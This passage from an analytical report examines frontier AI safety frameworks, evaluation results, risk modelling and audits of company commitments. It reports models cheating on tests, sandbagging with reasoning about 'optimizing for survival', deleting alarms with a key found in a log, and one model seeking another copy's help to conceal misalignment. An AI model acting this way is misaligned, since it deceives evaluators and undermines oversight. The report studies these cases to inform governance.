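| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. If a developer had promised to pause at a horizon of 50 hours, Sol would have triggered the pause under either alternative method but not under METR's standard one.

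The right way to score cheating depends on the danger being measured. A stolen answer should count as a failure if the concern is whether a model can do useful research, but if the concern is hacking, finding a way around the test is close to the ability people fear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem. In one simulated network, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alarms and then reached its target. OpenAI treated the exposed key as a flaw in the test and fixed it, after which the model failed, but a real intruder would have used the key too. A commitment should therefore set the scoring rule before the test, when nobody yet knows which rule would favor the developer.

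METR considered none of its three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own commitment could not have checked it.

### When a model recognises the test

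Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, can make it look less capable. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI, some of the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

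Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 95 percent of these and 5 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 860 pass, and five of those are dangerous. If a fifth of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect the test and hold back, 879 models pass, and 24 of those are dangerous. The chance that a passing model is dangerous rises from 0.6 to 2.7 percent. The pass rate rises only from 86 to 87.9 percent, so the tester has little warning that the test has become less reliable.

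Developers can correct for some of this. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a correct answer. This can greatly affect the result, since GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer on 30 percent of the questions in one biology test. Counting refusals as correct makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but more likely to report one the model doesn't have.

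Tests of a model's conduct are harder to correct. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR had reason to consider this because OpenAI had reported attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

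### Safeguards without proof

OpenAI has applied safeguards even when results were uncertain. Under its framework, the company rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 it gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

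The evidence was mixed. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent about as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on most tasks, but better at searching the literature. It answered four of ten hard literature-search questions, while o3 averaged 1.5. Experts OpenAI invited to try the agent found it could still give wrong details that would set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could push a model over it. It gave GPT-5 the same rating on the same grounds. Anthropic had similarly activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May without being sure its new model required them.

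In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated strong results on three early-warning benchmarks as necessary for the rating but not sufficient, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated networks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of real weaknesses in web applications, which OpenAI used to judge consistency, it scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The two models scored the same on the third benchmark. An outside company, Irregular, tested the new model on a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none. Given these results, OpenAI could have defended a lower rating if it had required proof of danger.

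The precaution required extra work and limited access to the model. OpenAI says the safeguards took several teams months to build. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company restricted high-risk security uses and delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send suspicious requests to a weaker model, though the company expected this to affect very little traffic. OpenAI also warned that legitimate security professionals might be affected while it adjusted the monitors.

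OpenAI also benefited. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company's treatment of ChatGPT agent as a model for the industry. OpenAI had also predicted the cyber rating. The system card for a model it released in November 2025 said that OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future. A company that can predict when its models will cross a threshold can prepare the safeguards in advance, which reduces the burden when they do.

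Under a rule of this kind, a developer must add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger as well as when it finds one, so better tests could save it money. But OpenAI could accept the rule because it could still launch both products with safeguards in place. These cases do not show that a company would accept months of delay on the same evidence. The rating has also become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company extended the cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in the company's new family, including the cheapest, "High" in both cyber and biology.

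### What the safeguards leave

The decision to launch GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how much risk remained after safeguards. An internal advisory group found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, but OpenAI's public account includes no estimate of the remaining risk.

Refusal rates come closest to measuring catastrophic risk. In a test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, ChatGPT agent avoided giving forbidden help with non-violent crimes 98.7 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring and account bans are meant to prevent that many attempts, so the remaining risk also depends on how quickly those safeguards work.

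Outsiders can do little to verify some safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's system card, argues that the company's security standard is vague and that outsiders would find it practically impossible to disprove a claim to have met it.

### From test scores to expected damage

Quantitative risk modelling tries to connect all three quantities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that if-then commitments never measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the required safeguards reduce it. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

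expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical case, ten attackers each make five attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The average damage is then $1 million a year. If an AI model brings in two more attackers and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the average rises to $1.8 million. Safeguards that keep attackers away from the model would bring the average back down, and the size of that reduction would measure the safeguards' effect.

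An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success. An attack with five steps has a 33 percent chance of success if each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a 59 percent chance if each succeeds 90 percent of the time. Small errors in the estimates for each step can therefore almost double the final estimate.

Data on these quantities are scarce, so the researchers showed experts benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier used the same approach to link one benchmark to a single factor. For the larger project, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware attacks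 on small and medium-sized businesses, required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. The process takes weeks or months.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare its estimates with people's, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could differ from the human ones more than tenfold.

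AI models available in late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They lowered it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the figures they started from. A few very high human estimates raised the average above the middle half of the distribution. Uncertainty grew with AI capability in nearly all the risk models, so the estimates are least reliable for the future systems that a commitment is meant to cover. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

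*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work for biology. Halstead and Righetti estimated how the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change under various hypothetical test results. In one case, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Such a model could convert the result of a laboratory trial into an estimate of risk, but the trial's uncertainty would carry over into that estimate.

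### Incidents and inside access

Records of real attacks can replace some of the guesswork in estimating cyber risk. According to the same methodology paper, Rodriguez and others used more than 12,000 incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks, then estimated how much AI reduces the resources needed for the hardest steps of each. The records are incomplete because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Figures more than a year old may also no longer apply.

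The main evidence about catastrophic risk is that no catastrophe has happened, but this puts only a loose limit on the risk. If the risk were constant at 1 percent a month, there would still be a 5 percent chance of going 298 months without a catastrophe. A developer relying only on a clean record would therefore need almost 25 years to show with 95 percent confidence that its risk was below 1 percent a month, and its models would change many times in that period.

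Outside evaluators with deep access can examine the causes of disasters before any occur. OpenAI gave METR a guardrail-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. This access helped METR judge whether OpenAI would notice dangerous behaviour, which METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot establish, but it did not make its estimate of the model's time horizon any more certain.

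METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether to set the limit in numbers

Researchers disagree about whether a commitment should state an explicit probability. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that it should, partly because people can test a number against events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. Numbers also show where experts disagree and can be compared with limits in industries such as aviation.

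The opposing concern is false precision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* acknowledges that it is hard to be confident in an exact total without being very confident in every component. For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues advised companies not to base decisions on risk estimates alone. As a compromise, Wisakanto and others, whose method the same paper describes, sort risks into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude.

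Suppose eight of nine assessors put a developer's hazard at 0.2 percent a month and the ninth puts it at 20 percent. Their average is 2.4 percent, above a ceiling of 1 percent, but their median is 0.2 percent, well below it. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal to average the assessors' estimates, this developer would have to stop because of one person's opinion. That may be right, if the ninth assessor has noticed something the others missed, but the ceiling doesn't help us decide whether it is.

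The burden of proof matters as much. If the plausible range is 0.1 to 10 percent a month, the ceiling would stop a developer that has promised a safety case, but not one that stops only on proof of danger. Publishing the estimates and the reasoning behind them is still worthwhile. But while estimates differ this much, a numerical limit cannot by itself justify a delay of several months to a developer that doubts the danger.

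### Which improvements a developer would want

Harder tests would reduce false alarms most directly. OpenAI's three canary benchmarks could not distinguish dangerous models from those that only might be. If researchers had shown that any truly "High" model would solve some of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex's score of zero would have ruled out that rating, and OpenAI could have launched it without the restrictions. Larger laboratory trials could also reduce false alarms in biology, as long as written questions exaggerate what novices can achieve, though a trial with newer models might find real uplift.

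Measuring safeguards better would also save money. The trigger would fire just as often, but a developer that could show a low residual risk would have less reason to delay.

Other improvements in measurement would mainly reveal danger. OpenAI describes its capability tests as lower bounds, so better prompting, better tools and further training will tend to raise scores and trigger commitments more often. Detecting sandbagging and monitoring how models behave inside the company will tend to have the same effect. Risk models could move estimates either way, but they can also check whether several abilities, each harmless alone, are dangerous in combination.

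Developers have little commercial reason to look for misses, so outside funders and regulators would do the most good by supporting that search and by ensuring that evaluators have the right, which METR lacked, to publish their conclusions about risk even when the evidence is confidential.

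## Audits of what developers promised, changed and kept

A company's published promises are easier to check than the dangers they refer to, because anyone can read them, compare them with earlier versions, and look for signs that the company kept them. Researchers have done all three, but almost entirely from documents that the companies chose to publish.

### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 percent on one it covers with important gaps, and 100 percent on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

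Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the totals matter less than the comparisons. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

One criterion is whether a company will stop development if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. No company scored above 50 percent, and the four that scored 50 percent each left a gap. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a pause in training but used weaker language about release. Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily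 shut a system down. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting seems more encouraging because METR recorded whether such conditions exist, while Stelling and colleagues judged how clearly they bind the company.

OpenAI's promise has a second gap because the company can end a halt in development partly by writing a document. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical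 capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The company had announced the revision in advance, but it had left the most demanding part of its promise unwritten until a model might already require it.

Most companies' triggers are vague. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. A vague trigger makes a promise less burdensome for the developer, which can still influence the chance that the trigger fires after gaining some of the benefits of promising.

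The companies also did not make some promises that look easy to write. All twelve scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, a protection that METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. On governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, a company that copied the best existing provisions would score 75 percent, but the median was 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have used such arrangements for decades, so the companies probably scored low more by choice than from ignorance. On risk analysis, a company that combined the best provisions would still score only 39 percent, which suggests that the methods have yet to be developed.

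Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they risk little by writing ambitious commitments. The acceptance condition predicts the same for a developer whose models are unlikely to set off the trigger. But Magic, Naver and Cohere, also outside the leading five, had the three lowest totals, so companies further from the frontier do not reliably make strong promises.

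The scores measure the text of each company's framework, not the quality of its commitments or its conduct. A company can earn points for a clear threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on what an assessor counts. Meta scores 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, helped third-placed G42 with its framework.

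### How a rival's conduct loosens a promise

Several companies have made their commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. In its announcement, OpenAI described the clause as a response to a rival's release, but the framework also covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which an outsider can rarely confirm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

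| Company and version | What loosens the promise | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, subject to the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model adds little risk compared with competitors' models | Count this in favour of deployment |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its model would not "uniquely" enable the attack | Treat the threshold as not reached |
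| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival has the dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | End a delay |

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. If OpenAI's scored 80 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 41, as long as overall risk did not rise much. If another rival then released one with safeguards scoring 20, the minimum would fall to 21. The least careful company with a dangerous model would set the minimum, although the condition on overall risk should limit how far a company with far more users than that rival could lower its safeguards.

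In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to resume racing supports restraint because it is a response to a breach. OpenAI's clause is closest to this, since it depends on what a rival did and requires confirmation. The Google DeepMind and Meta provisions rely on comparisons with existing risk or capability, so they could loosen a promise even when no rival has broken one. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards of this kind fall together, because each company's lower standard becomes part of the others' baseline. They also report a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

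### What changed between versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked commitments from one version of a framework to the next. The study covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and 710 commitment instances. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same matter in the newer one and recorded whether the commitment had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as additions.

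A change is material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength is not. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of these. For another 134, they named the commitment or the kind of commitment affected but not the direction or substance of the change. They left out the remaining 118, which readers could find only by comparing the two texts. The share of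 changes that went unidentified was 64 percent under the strict standard, which counts partial mentions as omissions, and 30 percent under the lenient one, which does not.

The study's other main finding is that 75 percent of traced changes (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 additions. If additions count as strengthening, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. But Meta's 2026 revision alone supplied 57 of the additions, and without Meta, weakenings are again the majority. These counts also give every change equal weight, whether it adds a promise to hold a meeting or removes a promise to halt training.

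| Revision | Commitments in older version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified changes (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
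| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account |

The older versions contain 536 commitments in total. The revisions weakened, removed or moved to another document about 43 percent of them, and strengthened about 14 percent. A customer or rival relying on a particular commitment should therefore expect a substantial chance that the next major revision will loosen it. Smaller revisions may weaken commitments less. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five of its revisions, and Zhu traced only one of these, which made five material changes.

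Companies sometimes changed a document without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file but kept the same version label. The new file narrowed the framework's scope by dropping models that match but do not surpass the most advanced ones.

### How far to trust the coding

A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, helped with the first pass of coding, and Zhu checked its quotations against the source texts. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, spot-checked 45 of the other 466, changed one, and accepted the rest. The model coded everything again in three fresh runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No person coded the material independently of Zhu, who had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis.

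Anthropic, which made the model, is one of the companies in the study. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's two traced revisions have some of the highest shares of weakening, and leaving the company out lowers the overall figure from 75 to 67 percent. But models from one family may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

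The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had fully or only partly announced the change. During the re-examination, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent and the share of changes that weakened a commitment from 77 to 75 percent. The finding about direction is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how often companies failed to announce changes.

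Zhu also reports that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, companies did not identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies seem to have mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely. This is weak evidence of concealment, and Zhu does not infer intent.

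### Why a weaker text may not mean weaker conduct

OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The 2025 version left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its change log. OpenAI still gave METR extensive access to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, but if it refuses such access in the future, outsiders can no longer object that it broke a promise.

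A revision can also bring a policy into line with what companies already do. Meta once said it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Since April 2026 it may deploy one if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or below. Zhu codes this as a weakening, although the new policy also requires evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. OpenAI already treated its own "High" models in much the same way. A developer usually gives up much less by promising to add safeguards than by promising not to release a model.

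Other changes make it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's conduct. Google DeepMind had tied one threshold to AI progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company may apply the new threshold as strictly as the old one, but outsiders no longer have a number to check against. The change could equally correct a badly chosen number, and reaching the threshold less often with harmless models does not reduce safety.

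### What companies did after promising

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies kept eight commitments they made to the American government from July 2023 onward. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the rest.

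The sixteen companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies.

| What the company promised | Companies that showed they had done it |
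|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

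Among the eight commitments, companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent. Half of them make no such products and so met the commitment automatically, but the other half still averaged 84 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

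This partly supports the suspicion that companies keep promises when doing so is cheap. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, and joining a forum takes little effort, whereas security against insiders is expensive and attracts no customers. But helping citizens understand AI should be cheap too, and no company earned the point for it. A reward scheme for reported flaws need not cost much either, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Visible commercial benefit seems to explain the pattern better than cost alone, though Wang and colleagues measured neither.

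Scores also depend on disclosure, so a company with excellent security may score zero if it says little about its defences to avoid helping attackers. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study cannot show that the promises changed companies' behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average and those that signed that September scored 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fit the commitments better. None of the 30 indicators required a company to delay a model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company would keep a risk-linked commitment once the measured risk triggered it.

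In other cases, developers more clearly missed their promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds on cyber tests in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds. Six signatories of the Seoul pledge had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. Publishing a framework is far easier than delaying a model, so these failures show that developers can miss even easy promises when nobody enforces them.

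### What legal force changes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. If a delay would cost a company $100 million, even a guaranteed $1 million fine would offset only 1 percent of what it saves by breaking its promise. Repeated fines or the embarrassment of an official finding may still deter violations.

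A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A regulator could prove that a company missed a promised jailbreak rate of 1 percent, but would struggle to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate". The European Union's Code of Practice limits this vagueness by setting criteria that a signatory's framework must meet.

There is some evidence that companies adjust their promises to match the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, explaining in its change log that it was aligning the schedule with regulatory obligations. The European code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty with a general test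 of whether "systemic risk", a term from European law, is acceptable. xAI did not explain the change, so any link to the law is a guess.

The wider record does not show companies rushing to promise less. Six of the revisions Zhu traced came before California's law took effect and six after. From the earlier group to the later one, the share of traced changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78 to 72 percent, and the number of additions rose from 52 to 121, though Meta accounts for most of that rise. Companies knew the law was coming, and six revisions on each side are too few to isolate its effect.

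The law seems to get developers to publish documents. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. Anthropic later moved commitments on security audits out of its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers the subject in more general terms, so the commitments may have gained legal force but become less detailed.

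Both regimes also make companies explain revisions. California requires the modified framework and a justification within thirty days of a material change, and the European code calls for a change log that states how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every commitment affected. Where companies gave an account of a revision, 60 percent of changes went unidentified on the strict measure before California's law took effect, and 67 percent afterwards. Zhu found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. A regulator could examine that revision, but the missing account does not establish a breach, because California's law does not define "material modification".

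Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. A company could still weaken a promise, but doing so would hurt its reputation more, and honest revisions would still be easy to make.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are among the laws that give published frameworks legal weight or require audits. An audit raises the chance of discovering a breach, which matters more than the size of a fine that a company never expects to pay. But an auditor who reads only the current framework will accept every earlier weakening as the baseline, so a useful audit has to start with the older versions.

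## Case history: Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. The company has published every version of the policy, and the person who led the rewrite has explained at length what he thought was wrong with the old version.

### The promise to pause

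The first version set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic called these protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI.

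The first escape clause was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. A competitor that merely had weaker safeguards would not have fitted that description.

While models were far from the dangerous levels, the promise required little beyond testing, but the testing proved harder than expected. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had replaced some test tasks without amending the policy that named them. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.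 This means that in 2023 it had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. The company judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

### More room in the second version

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but gave Anthropic more freedom to decide when the promise applied. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the differences. The company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than name its tests in advance. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It dropped the sixfold buffer. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help now triggered further tests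 instead of stronger safeguards.

The affirmative case was stricter in one way, because Anthropic had to argue that a model was safe enough, much as in a safety case. But outsiders can check a named test more easily than an argument, and Anthropic itself judged whether its argument was sufficient.

The escape clause also became broader. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the American government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this made all of Anthropic's protections conditional in principle.

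In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, which is probably true, but the change also let the company approach the next level without having decided how to tell when a model had reached it.

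### Turning on the ASL-3 safeguards

The policy first required major action from Anthropic in May 2025, when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. According to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work mainly on the policy, the company still had no compelling evidence nine months later that the risk was high, despite paying for a randomised trial.

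To prevent misuse, Anthropic had planned four layers of safeguards: vetting customers who needed looser restrictions, screening requests and answers in real time with classifiers, examining suspicious conversations more closely afterwards, and responding quickly to newly discovered jailbreaks. To prevent theft of the weights, it planned to require several people to approve access to them, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes very large files slow to steal.

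Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month, amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but the change also brought the standard closer to what the company could achieve. Karnofsky writes that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

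Most of what outsiders know about the resources required comes from Karnofsky, who describes a great deal of work across the company but gives no total cost. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, and update them as the products changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure partners selling the models on other platforms used the same protections.

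He believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he isn't sure this goal deserved so much effort. He also worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security. Still, the company could meet these requirements and keep selling its models, as OpenAI did after its "High" ratings.

### A level out of reach

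Staff generally understood the next level to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time. Without it, the company would have had to pause, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

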